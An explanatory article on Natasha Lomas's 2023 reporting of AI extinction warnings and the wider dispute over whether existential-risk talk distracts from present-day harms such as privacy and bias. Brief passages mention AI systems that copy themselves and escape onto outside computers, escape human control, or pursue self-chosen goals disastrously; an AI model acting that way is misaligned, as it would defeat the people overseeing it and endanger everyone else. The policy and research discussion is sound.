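# Natasha Lomas on AI extinction warnings and present-day AI harms

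## Lomas and the AI warnings of 2023

Natasha Lomas is a technology journalist based in Europe who spent more than twelve years at TechCrunch, a news site about start-ups and the technology industry. In 2023, while she worked there, researchers and company executives issued public warnings that artificial intelligence could do catastrophic harm, including human extinction. Lomas reported on the best known of them. Her coverage was part of a wider argument that year over whether the warnings were a sensible response to a fast-moving technology, a distraction from damage that AI systems were already doing, or good business for the companies involved.

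Lomas left TechCrunch in April 2025, BusinessCloud reported, a month after a private equity firm bought the site. Waugh (2025), in *Around ten staff axed in Techcrunch move to scrap Europe coverage*, quotes her farewell statement, in which she called her work "public interest reporting" and wrote that the impacts of digital technology "continue to be unevenly and even sharply felt". She then worked as a freelance reporter and editor, and as tech editor of Euractiv, a political news site in Brussels. Resilience Media, where she is an editor-at-large, lists the Euractiv post as current, but The Org's profile page, *Natasha Lomas*, lists it as a past position. The Org gives her interests as tech policy, privacy and data protection, and algorithmic accountability, which means holding the people who build or use automated systems responsible for what those systems do. MWC Barcelona's speaker page,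 *Natasha Lomas*, adds the regulation of platform power. A reporter with these interests would probably approach an extinction warning with questions about data and accountability, but the interests are not evidence of what she wrote.

### The pause letter, March 2023

The sequence began with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. In the letter (the "pause letter" from here on), the institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to one quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which independent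 experts would then audit. The institute's longer-term demands included new regulatory authorities, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to tell synthetic material from real, and liability for harm that AI causes.

By 5 May the Future of Life Institute had counted 27,565 signatures on its open letter calling for a pause. Elon Musk signed, as did Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and two of the most prominent academics in the field, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A few research scientists at DeepMind also signed, but the heads of the leading laboratories did not. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the text in consultation with Bengio, Russell and others, and most signatories first heard of it when asked to sign.

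The letter's central demand relied on the phrase "more powerful than GPT-4", which nobody had defined. In FAQs published nine days after the letter's date, the institute suggested the amount of computation in a training run as a workable proxy and said a pause could apply above some threshold, but it gave no figure. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause".

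Critics were only partly right that the letter was about remote dangers. Its first two rhetorical questions concern propaganda and lost jobs, before it turns to nonhuman minds that might replace us and to "loss of control of our civilization". Its first footnote cites a paper on language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors, and Bender soon became one of the sharpest critics of such warnings. But the letter does not address discrimination or privacy. In its FAQs, the institute listed discrimination alongside misinformation, environmental damage and several other harms, but again left out privacy. It insisted that working on these harms and on advanced AI were "not mutually exclusive challenges".

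### Altman's Senate testimony, 16 May

Two months later Altman testified before a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee and asked for regulation. Hendrix (2023) published a rush transcript of the hearing in *Transcript*. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had signed the pause letter.

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three concrete reforms. Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also called for safety standards based on tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers, and for audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency. When asked where to set the threshold for licensing, he said one based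 on computing power would be easiest, but he preferred one based on abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create novel biological agents. He said smaller companies, open-source developers and individual researchers should face lighter rules.

When Senator Mazie Hirono pressed Altman on present harms such as faked images, he agreed that labels on generated images would be good policy. He then said that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most tasks.

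His three points also left out training data, which Marcus and Montgomery both wanted companies to disclose. When Senator Jon Ossoff raised privacy, Altman said that a national privacy law would be good and that users should be able to keep their data out of training. He then clarified that he meant what people type into the system, not material that companies collect from the public web. A journalist who covers data protection would see that as a large exclusion.

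IBM's Montgomery argued instead for rules on particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, and saw no need for a new agency. Marcus wanted a safety review before wide release, modeled on the US drug regulator's, and a monitoring body with the power to recall products. The common summary of the hearing, that "the industry asked for regulation", covers at least two incompatible requests.

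Extinction hardly came up. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman answered about jobs. When Marcus pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, Altman said it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", but did not specify how. When he next testified to Congress, in May 2025, his emphasis had shifted, and he stressed that ill-considered regulation should not slow down American AI, as Fortune (2025) reported.

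### Downing Street, 24 May

Eight days after the hearing, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The same three had met President Biden earlier in the month. The UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) is a joint statement, so both sides accepted its wording. They discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The gravest category of risk was therefore included in a government communiqué six days before the extinction statement appeared.

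The parties discussed voluntary actions that the laboratories were "considering", and the executives agreed to work with a government taskforce on AI that had £100 million of initial funding. The joint statement contains no binding commitment or deadline, and it does not cover discrimination, privacy or the use of other people's data. The only participants it names are the three executives, Sunak and the technology secretary, Chloe Smith.

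### The extinction statement, 30 May

The *Statement on AI Risk*, published by the San Francisco nonprofit Center for AI Safety, was the shortest of the warnings and spread the most widely. It is a single 22-word sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lomas covered the statement for TechCrunch the day it came out.

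Roose (2023) reported in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement. This time the signatories included the laboratory heads Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks, also signed. The award's third winner, Yann LeCun of Meta, did not, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leader from Meta had. Musk and Wozniak did not sign either. Bengio and Russell signed both documents, which makes it hard to treat the two as the work of rival camps. Signatories from outside computing included the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe, the former Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid and the environmentalist Bill McKibben.

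In a preamble, the center said that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and that a "succinct" statement might make this easier and show how many experts were concerned. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, gave Chan and O'Brien of the Associated Press the more tactical reason that a single sentence could hold together a coalition whose members disagreed about which risks were most likely and what to do about them. He told Roose that "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message.

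This left the statement with little content. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the signatories did not say what the risks were, how severe they judged them, how anyone might reduce them or whose job that would be. The statement proposes no rule, whereas people who signed the pause letter endorsed a specific act that an observer could later check. It also gives no probability. The press release's headline put the risk of extinction "on Scale with Nuclear War", which is stronger than what people signed, because someone can think that a danger deserves priority alongside nuclear war while believing it much less likely.

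Meyer (2023), in the Fortune newsletter *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, offered a less generous explanation for the brevity. The lack of detail, he wrote, was "no doubt a big draw" for signatories such as Altman and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, because it magnified the apparent power of their technology without limiting what they could do next. This is compatible with Hendrycks's account, since the same vagueness can both unite academics and suit executives. But Meyer offered no evidence about anyone's motives, and Altman had proposed remedies elsewhere. Besides his licensing plan, he and two colleagues had called a week earlier for an international AI safety body modelled on the agency that seeks to control the use of nuclear weapons.

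The date mattered too, because American and European officials were meeting in Sweden that day and were expected to discuss AI regulation. The European Union was also negotiating its AI Act, a risk-based law. Altman had recently threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over the act, then partly retracted the threat.

### The terms of the dispute

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or another irreversible catastrophe for humanity. DW summarised several ways Bengio had said AI might pose one. In one, people give a very capable system a broad target, and the system works out its own intermediate goals for reaching it, with disastrous results for everyone else.

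*Present-day harms* are harms that people attribute to AI systems already in use, such as privacy violations, discrimination, misinformation and unlicensed use of data. As an example, Marcus told the senators that a chatbot had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. The two categories differ mostly in timing and in the kind of evidence available. Size is a poor way to tell them apart because, as Meyer argued, a harm can affect a whole society without threatening to end it. He gave social media as an example.

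The *distraction argument* is the claim that talk of existential risk takes attention or resources away from present-day harms. For example, a parliament with ten days for hearings on AI might spend them all on future superintelligence and never question companies about the data they have collected. The *commercial-interest argument* is the claim that AI companies publicise extreme risks because this benefits their business. For example, a chief executive who warns that future versions of a product might overpower humanity is also telling investors that the product line has great potential.

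*Regulatory capture* is a regulated industry's success in bending rules or regulators to serve its own interests. It would be capture if the largest laboratories helped to design a licence so expensive that only they could afford it, and so kept out smaller rivals. In the Senate hearing, Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he had just proposed. Altman replied that he loved his current job, and someone, presumably Altman (the transcript runs the speakers together), offered to send recommendations for people who could. The exchange shows why people worried about capture, since a regulator short of expertise might come to depend on the companies it oversees. But offering names is not itself capture, and Altman had asked for lighter treatment of small firms in the same hearing.

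People often make these last three claims together. On the day of the extinction statement, Bender tweeted that "AI bros" shout about a monster "to distract everyone from their practices", which she said included data theft, heavy energy use and the scaling up of biases; Goudarzi (2023) quoted the tweet in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The tweet contains a claim about effect (people look away from present-day harms) and a claim about motive (the speakers want them to). Either could be true without the other. McKibben, who campaigns on climate change, has no obvious stake in AI sales, yet his signature could still draw attention from other causes, and Meyer asked him about that. A company might also stress extinction purely for profit and fail to distract anyone, because reporters and regulators keep asking about privacy.

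Capture is an outcome, so proving distraction or commercial interest does not establish it. A company can seek favourable rules and fail to get them, or win them by talking about jobs and competition with China without mentioning extinction. Each claim needs its own evidence. The evidence for distraction is what the press, funders and legislators attended to, and for commercial interest it is what the companies gained and what they lobbied for in private. For capture, it is the rules that governments went on to adopt. Whether these claims are true does not settle whether the existential risk was real or negligible.

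## How Lomas reported the extinction statement

This account of Lomas's report of 30 May 2023 relies on other publications that quote or cite it, so it cannot cover all of her sources or wording. Those publications include the headline, two critical passages and a reply from the statement's organiser.

The headline began "OpenAI's Altman and other AI giants", which put the companies first. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's press release had begun "Top AI Scientists". Editors often write headlines, so this is weak evidence about Lomas.

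### The two critical passages

A day later, Rae Hodge quoted both passages in *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023), a Salon article about the backlash against the statement. In the first, Lomas wrote that it "speaks volumes about existing AI power structures" that executives at OpenAI, DeepMind, Stability AI and Anthropic were "so happy to band and chatter together" in public about existential risk. She added that they were much more reluctant to get together to discuss "harms their tools can be seen causing right now".

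In the second passage, Lomas pointed out that the statement did not call for a pause in development, "which would risk freezing OpenAI's lead in the generative AI field". Instead, she wrote, it "lobbies policymakers to focus on risk mitigation", while OpenAI was "crowdfunding efforts to shape 'democratic processes for steering AI'".

Mano Singham's 5 June post on Freethought Blogs, *Existential alarms about AI and longtermism*, copies Hodge's paragraphs, including Lomas's words, so it adds no independent confirmation.

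Hodge, not Lomas, described the statement as a "panic-push" effort and called fear "a powerful sales tool", though their language is easy to confuse, especially in Singham's version. The other critics in the article are also Hodge's sources, including Cheryl Rofer, a retired nuclear scientist who called the extinction claim "BS", and Émile Torres, a historian of human extinction. Torres tweeted that the signatories would never sign a similar document about harms that AI companies already cause, which is close to Lomas's first passage but more absolute. There is no evidence that Lomas quoted either of them. Writers collecting criticism tend to pick a report's sharpest lines, so the rest of Lomas's piece may well have been milder.

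### Hendrycks's reply

An online encyclopedia's entry on the extinction statement cites Lomas's report for two remarks by Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. He named "systemic bias, misinformation, malicious use, cyberattacks, and weaponization" as important and urgent risks, alongside extinction. He also said that societies can manage several risks at once, so the choice is "not 'either/or' but 'yes/and.'"

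Hendrycks's remarks directly answer the distraction argument. If the citation is accurate, Lomas's readers, unlike Hodge's, got that answer in the same article as her criticism. The citation does not show whether Hendrycks made the remarks to Lomas or somewhere else, how prominently she placed them, or whether she went on to dispute them. But it counts against any suggestion that she reported only the critics' side.

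### Whose motives, and which harms

Lomas questioned the motives of executives and, in the second passage, of one company. Neither passage mentions the academics on the list, whose signatures are harder to explain by business interest. Hinton had quit Google weeks before the statement and, as Meyer noted, had held back from criticising any company while he worked there.

Her first passage also contains the factual claim that the companies' leaders would rather come together over existential risk than over present-day harms. The events of that month mostly support it. Three of the leaders agreed to a joint text at Downing Street that mentioned disinformation, but that was at a meeting with the prime minister rather than part of a campaign of their own. The coverage includes no joint statement by the same executives devoted to present-day harms.

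It is not clear which present-day harms Lomas had in mind, since her quoted words are general. The only itemised list traced to her report comes from Hendrycks, whose organisation published the statement she was criticising.

The line about freezing OpenAI's lead is ambiguous. If every laboratory stopped work, OpenAI would stay ahead, and its executives might be happy with that. But Lomas seems to have meant that a pause would hurt the company. The pause letter's proposal would have done so, because it covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4. Rivals with weaker models could have kept training until they caught up, while OpenAI paused.

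### Which arguments she made

Lomas implied the commercial-interest argument. She tied the content of the statement to OpenAI's position in the market, and most readers would take her to mean that the company had backed a warning that did not hurt its business. In the quoted lines, though, she did not say that this was why its executives signed.

The omission of policies from the statement suited OpenAI, but that does not show that OpenAI asked for it. The Center for AI Safety published the statement, and Hendrycks had his own reason for leaving out policies, which was to keep the coalition broad. He told Meyer's colleague Jeremy Kahn that he hoped the statement would inspire "additional thought on policies that could actually reduce these risks". Bengio and Russell had also signed the pause letter, so some of the signatories did not object to a pause.

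It is unclear whether Lomas made the distraction argument. She contrasted what executives were willing to discuss together with what they avoided, which is a point about their priorities. She did not say in either passage that their talk draws other people's attention away from present-day harms, as the distraction argument claims. Someone who already believes that argument will probably read it into her words.

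The quoted lines also don't contain an explicit charge of regulatory capture, since Lomas neither uses the term nor names a rule that the companies had succeeded in changing to their advantage. The phrases about "power structures" and lobbying policymakers, and the remark about OpenAI's interest in shaping democratic processes, do suggest a worry that companies were trying to influence their own oversight. TechCrunch published an article on existential risk and regulatory capture in October 2023, but its byline is unconfirmed, so it is not evidence of her view.

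### Her reporting on ChatGPT and privacy

Two other articles that Lomas wrote for TechCrunch in 2023, both about ChatGPT, provide limited evidence on whether rights and accountability were a steady concern of hers. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, which catalogues reports on how companies behave, lists them under its own titles. On 30 August, Lomas (2023), in *Poland: ChatGPT faces complaint for alleged privacy violations*, covered a privacy researcher's complaint that OpenAI had breached the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Three weeks later, Lomas (2023), in *Poland launches investigation into OpenAI over alleged violations of privacy rights*, reported that Poland had begun investigating ChatGPT after the complaint.

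*Polish privacy researcher files complaint against OpenAI for alleged GDPR violations* (2023), from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, summarised TechCrunch's August story without naming Lomas. The researcher alleged failures of "lawful basis, transparency, fairness, data access rights, and privacy by design". A lawful basis is a ground the GDPR allows for processing personal data. Access rights let people find out what data a company holds about them, and privacy by design means building in protections from the start. These duties already bound OpenAI in Europe, unlike the licence for future systems that Altman had proposed to the Senate.

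Within four months of the extinction statement, Lomas was reporting on whether OpenAI complied with existing law. This fits the emphasis on present-day harms in the Salon passages, but it is modest evidence. A catalogue about human rights would include her privacy stories whatever else she wrote that year, and a reporter covering European technology policy would probably have covered a Polish investigation of ChatGPT anyway. The passage about lobbying policymakers is the only independent evidence of her view on the laboratory leaders' own calls for regulation.

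### Other coverage that week

Lomas's scepticism was common, but some outlets published mainly straight reports, including Roose's in The New York Times and one by DW. Fortune published both a straight report and a sceptical newsletter. Bove's (2023) news story, *Sam Altman and other technologists warn that A.I. poses a ‘risk of extinction’*, appeared at 10:32 a.m. New York time, and Meyer's newsletter followed before 1 p.m.

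Meyer made the distraction argument more openly than Lomas did in the passages that Salon quoted. He objected that the statement drew attention away from "immediate, demonstrable risks" such as propaganda and bias and towards possible long-term ones. He also feared that it would feed a moral panic, which rarely makes for good policy. But he allowed that the extinction risk might be real, and he asked McKibben, a signatory, whether signing might draw attention away from the climate cause. McKibben replied that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years ago and was "always hopeful that we might actually address one of these challenges" in time. His answer leaves open whether attention to one danger comes at the expense of another.

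The clearest hint of regulatory capture appeared in the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023). Most of the article is a plain account of the statement, including the Center for AI Safety's eight categories of AI risk, which range from chemical weapons to personalised disinformation. Near the end, the newspaper cited the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz, who called the center's funding opaque and speculated that the publicity might be linked to AI executives' calls for regulation. The newspaper added that social media companies such as Facebook had asked for regulation in the past and then got "a seat at the table" when the laws were written. The center did not immediately answer questions about its funding, and the newspaper offered no evidence of a link. The article closes with the newspaper's own columnist Brian Merchant, who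 had argued in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" was good marketing for someone in Altman's position.

Futurism was blunter about money. Its writer found it ironic that Altman was warning of extinction while building the technology, and concluded that he was "looking out for his bottom line". But the writer also thought it "definitely a good thing" that the head of the best-known AI company was worried. The piece does not mention privacy, bias or any other present-day harm, so it does not make the distraction argument.

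Both arguments appear in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype* and come from Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which promotes ethical AI development. Baker called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" and said that hypothetical risks distracted the public and regulators from concrete harms. Baker's examples were algorithmic harm, exploited labour, stolen data and resource use that worsens climate change. This list is much fuller than anything in Lomas's quoted words.

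DAIR also recirculated a text it had first published in March, the *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter*. The pause letter had cited *Stochastic Parrots*, a paper by Bender, Gebru and their co-authors. In response, they wrote that the harms of AI are "real and present and follow from the acts of people and corporations". They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices, and warned against distraction by a "fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". DAIR could reuse the text because its objection also applied to the extinction statement, but the text did not address anything specific to that statement.

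Popular Science also printed the other side, quoting Hendrycks's view that it would be reckless either to prioritise present harms exclusively or to ignore them. Lomas's report includes much the same reply. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff had dismissed the statement in an essay as "a form of bluffing", but he was kinder about the signatories in an email to the magazine: "They mean well. Most of them."

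Academics writing on the same day shared Lomas's interest in power. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued from the history of technology that the greatest risks come from the people who control it. Elsewhere, the headline of Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’* also joked that the executives were searching for the culprit, and on 2 June The Atlantic published Matteo Wong's essay "AI Doomerism Is a Decoy".

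These few outlets are not a representative sample, so they cannot show what share of the coverage was sceptical, but they do show that little in Lomas's quoted criticism was unusual for that week. Her article was perhaps more distinctive because she expressed doubts about motive in her own voice, under a conventional news headline. The Los Angeles Times drew its doubts largely from Kantrowitz and Merchant. Meyer also voiced doubts directly, but in a newsletter, where readers expect opinion.

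Her colleagues went further in an episode of the TechCrunch Podcast about the statement, in which host Darrell Etherington and Devin Coldewey discussed "why AI doomerism is overblown" and whether the alarm was "self-serving theater". The episode notes do not mention Lomas, and nothing else shows that she shared their view that the danger was exaggerated. In the lines Salon quoted, she criticises the people giving the warning but does not say how likely she thought extinction was.

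## Does talk of extinction draw attention from present harms?

Lomas contrasted the executives' eagerness to discuss extinction with their reluctance to discuss present harms, and Hendrycks answered that societies can manage both. Neither remark settles whether talk of extinction diverts other people's attention, as the distraction argument claims. The argument has lasted well beyond 2023. In September 2026 Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, complained that a debate about whether AI will doom or save humanity leaves out data centres and military uses. Weeks later Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, reported the view of Timnit Gebru, a co-author of *Stochastic Parrots*, that the executives themselves are the existential risk.

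### The steps of the argument

Spelled out, the distraction argument is a causal chain:

1. **Attention is limited.** This is plainly true of institutions with fixed timetables or budgets. It is less clear for the public, because a frightening story about AI might bring in people who had ignored the subject altogether.
2. **Existential risk takes a larger share.** Counts of articles, hearings or grants before and after spring 2023 would show whether it did.
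3. **Present-day harms get less attention than they otherwise would.** A fall in coverage or funding would be good evidence. A rise would not refute the claim, since ChatGPT increased interest in everything to do with AI and the rise might have been bigger without the warnings.
4. **Policy on present-day harms suffers.** The best evidence would be a weakened or abandoned law on, say, biased hiring software, with records showing that lawmakers had turned to extinction instead.

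Few people dispute that existential risk gained attention in 2023, but people disagree about what that attention displaced. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper replying to a *Nature* editorial against "doomsday" talk, notes that the question had reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament.

### What readers worry about

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, report the most direct test in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Each treatment group read five headlines with short lead texts on one topic: existential threats, immediate harms or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New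 York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the comparison.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. If the distraction argument holds for readers, people who have just read about extinction should rate immediate harms lower than the control group. The table gives the estimated effects of the existential headlines.

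| What participants rated | Scale | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* (Study 1) | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* (Study 1) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

*Asterisks mark effects that remain statistically significant at the 5% level after a correction for testing many hypotheses at once.*

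The headlines changed beliefs about catastrophe as expected, although the effect in Study 3 was no longer significant after the correction when capability was measured on a 1–10 scale. Most of the estimated effects for immediate harms are positive, the opposite of what the distraction argument implies. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

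The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms, which is what distraction would produce. It only just missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). Hoes and Gilardi ran Study 3 partly to see whether earlier results would repeat, and this one did not. But participants in Study 3 rated every statement, instead of one chosen at random as in Study 2. All 4,800 of them were also American, whereas half of those in Study 2 were British, so an effect confined to British readers could have gone unnoticed.

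In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes concluded cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, was less careful, taking the experiments to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

That is too strong, because the experiments measure readers' concern after a single exposure to headlines. Rating scales also let participants mark everything as serious, whereas a minister choosing the subject of a summit, or a committee chair with three free afternoons, has to prioritize. Voters could remain just as worried about biased algorithms while their government spent the year on superintelligence. The experiments are good evidence against one version of the argument, in which frightening headlines make the public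 forget about everyday harms, but they provide little evidence about legislators' agendas.

### What the news covered

Newspapers do have limited space, and existential risk also looks like a minor theme there. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles about AI published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to identify and summarise the negative impacts in each article, then sort them into categories that two of the researchers had developed on a sample of 1,060. This left 16,312 articles from 157 news sites in 27 countries.

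About half of the articles (50.6%) mentioned societal risks, such as job losses and political deception. Legal and rights-related risks came next at 32.9%, then cognitive risks such as over-reliance on AI (14.2%), unsafe content such as child abuse material (8.3%), existential risks (7.2%) and environmental risks (1.9%). An article could count towards several categories. Privacy alone appeared in 13.6% of articles and discrimination and bias in 13.0%, each nearly twice the share that mentioned existential risks.

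These figures suggest that the press had not lost interest in present-day harms. The neglect of environmental damage, one of Lennard's complaints, is real, but talk of extinction probably didn't cause it, since the topic appeared in only 7% of articles.

The study has some serious gaps, though. It pools almost three years of coverage, so it can't show whether articles about privacy became scarcer when the extinction statement came out. It counts all articles equally, but a front-page warning from Altman probably reached more people than several routine stories about data protection. Allaham and colleagues could not retrieve most of the articles they had identified, often because of paywalls, and their sample has nothing from Latin America. GPT-4o's sorting was also mediocre, averaging 0.60 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy. The researchers reported only the six of twelve categories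 in which it caught at least 70% of the relevant cases.

### Searches, followers and grants

Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, looked for signs of displacement in late 2023. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rely on that analysis for much of their empirical case against the distraction argument. Grunewald used five strands of evidence and regarded none of them as conclusive alone:

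- **Policy.** President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 when extinction was a live topic, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement.
- **Google searches.** Interest in prominent AI ethics researchers and organisations mostly held steady or grew after the spring. A simple statistical model suggested that interest in existential risk slightly reduced searches about copyright, but for most topics the effect was indistinguishable from zero.
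- **Twitter followers.** Researchers known for work on present-day harms seem to have gained followers faster during and after the wave of warnings.
- **Funding.** The Ford Foundation gave DAIR, Gebru's institute, $1.1 million in August 2023, having given it $1 million in 2021.
- **Environmentalism.** Grunewald asked whether concern about climate change had crowded out work on nearer problems such as air pollution, and found no clear answer.

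These measures track attention and money, so they are a useful supplement to the survey experiments. They rule out a sudden collapse in support for work on present-day harms, but not a slower or smaller loss. Foundations can take a year or more to change direction. The searches and follower counts come from months when interest in AI was soaring, so Gebru might have gained even more followers if nobody had mentioned extinction. Grunewald conceded that the statistical model probably left out other causes.

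### The case for distraction

Defenders of the argument can accept nearly all of this evidence, because their best case is about how powerful institutions set priorities. Nancy Jecker and other bioethicists have argued that ethical questions are neglected when existential risk dominates discussion. The most developed version comes from AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates the effects of automated systems. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take long-term risks seriously and accept that work on them could, in theory, complement work on present-day harms. They think it stops doing so once people give extinction overriding weight.

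They have in mind longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions today, and its use of expected value, which multiplies the size of an outcome by its probability. Suppose a trillion people could live in the future if humanity survives, and a programme lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. Its expected benefit is a million lives. Almost nothing a government could do about unfair credit scoring would match that, and assuming a larger future can always offset a smaller probability. So people who reason this way will say that both problems matter but always fund work on extinction. Loi and colleagues object that the probabilities are personal guesses about unprecedented events, and that the calculations leave no room for rights that no benefit elsewhere can outweigh.

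As evidence of influence, they cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, directed to AI safety research. They add that one of the foundation's fellowships placed a staff member with Martin Heinrich, later one of four senators who led the US Senate's work on AI policy. This shows money and access, but it doesn't show that the money would otherwise have gone to work on discrimination, or that Heinrich neglected the subject. The philosophical point is stronger, but it applies only to people who accept the arithmetic. Someone can sign a statement about extinction simply because they don't want the eight billion people now alive to die.

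For Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, the neglected harm is the power of the AI companies themselves. Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn’t just polarized, it’s worse than that* (2023) reported that in June 2023 she saw extinction talk as an attempt to divert the world's attention from bias, disinformation and mass surveillance. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) quotes her as saying in November 2025 that science-fiction scenarios were diverting public conversation while three or four companies amassed unprecedented power "in plain sight". That wording is second-hand and lacks independent confirmation. The Irish Times' *Rapid growth of AI poses ‘profound’ threat to privacy* (2025) reported directly on her speech at a Paris summit in February 2025, where she also attacked concentrated power, but it does not mention extinction.

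The evidence so far largely doesn't test her version of the claim. The immediate harms that Hoes and Gilardi name are mainly bias, misinformation and job losses. Allaham and colleagues had a category for structure and power, but GPT-4o performed so poorly on it that they dropped it from their results.

### Two camps, or many?

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the distraction argument from newspaper articles and blog posts to test its premises. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk has four effects that distract from present-day harms: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies steer debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. They asked of each effect whether it had happened, whether talk of extinction had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

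Investment in generative AI soared to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation than warnings of doom. They also pointed to legislation in California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. They concluded that the argument was "largely unsupported", but accepted that some trade-offs are real. For example, a regulator worried about bias might make companies clean up their training data, which might do nothing to prevent a takeover by AI.

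The California example is a good one because it concerns laws rather than moods. But it shows only the outcome of the legislative process. The legislature also spent time on the bill that Newsom vetoed, and nobody knows what it would otherwise have done with that time. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. His affiliation is no reason to dismiss the paper's reasoning, but a reader might want more empirical evidence than Grunewald's early figures.

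Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, question the division of AI views into two rival camps, one for "ethics" and one for "alignment". They trace much of the quarrel to a factual disagreement over whether AI that escapes human control is a serious possibility or a negligible one. People who think it negligible will see any attention to it as wasted. Yet both camps distrust AI companies, want stronger regulation and support many of the same policies. Bristow and colleagues acknowledge that companies can benefit from extinction talk, and they don't declare the distraction argument false. They treat the claim that the two concerns compete for resources as disputed and think researchers should test it.

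A panel at Davos in January 2026 illustrates the overlap. It included Whittaker and Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. In the transcript published with Digital Watch's *Town Hall* (2026), Tegmark was asked for the most urgent ethical problem in AI. He began with companies that sell chatbot "girlfriends" to 12-year-olds before turning to superintelligence, and he wanted binding safety standards for both. Whittaker was more sceptical of the question, because she thought calling such problems "ethical" treated them as an afterthought.

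### The Bletchley Park summit

The British government's AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, is the best available test of the argument in policy. Sunak's government chose to focus on "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and especially on misuse and loss of control. Three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and the other with threats to democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said they did not mean to play down bias or misinformation, which they thought existing national and international processes could handle better.

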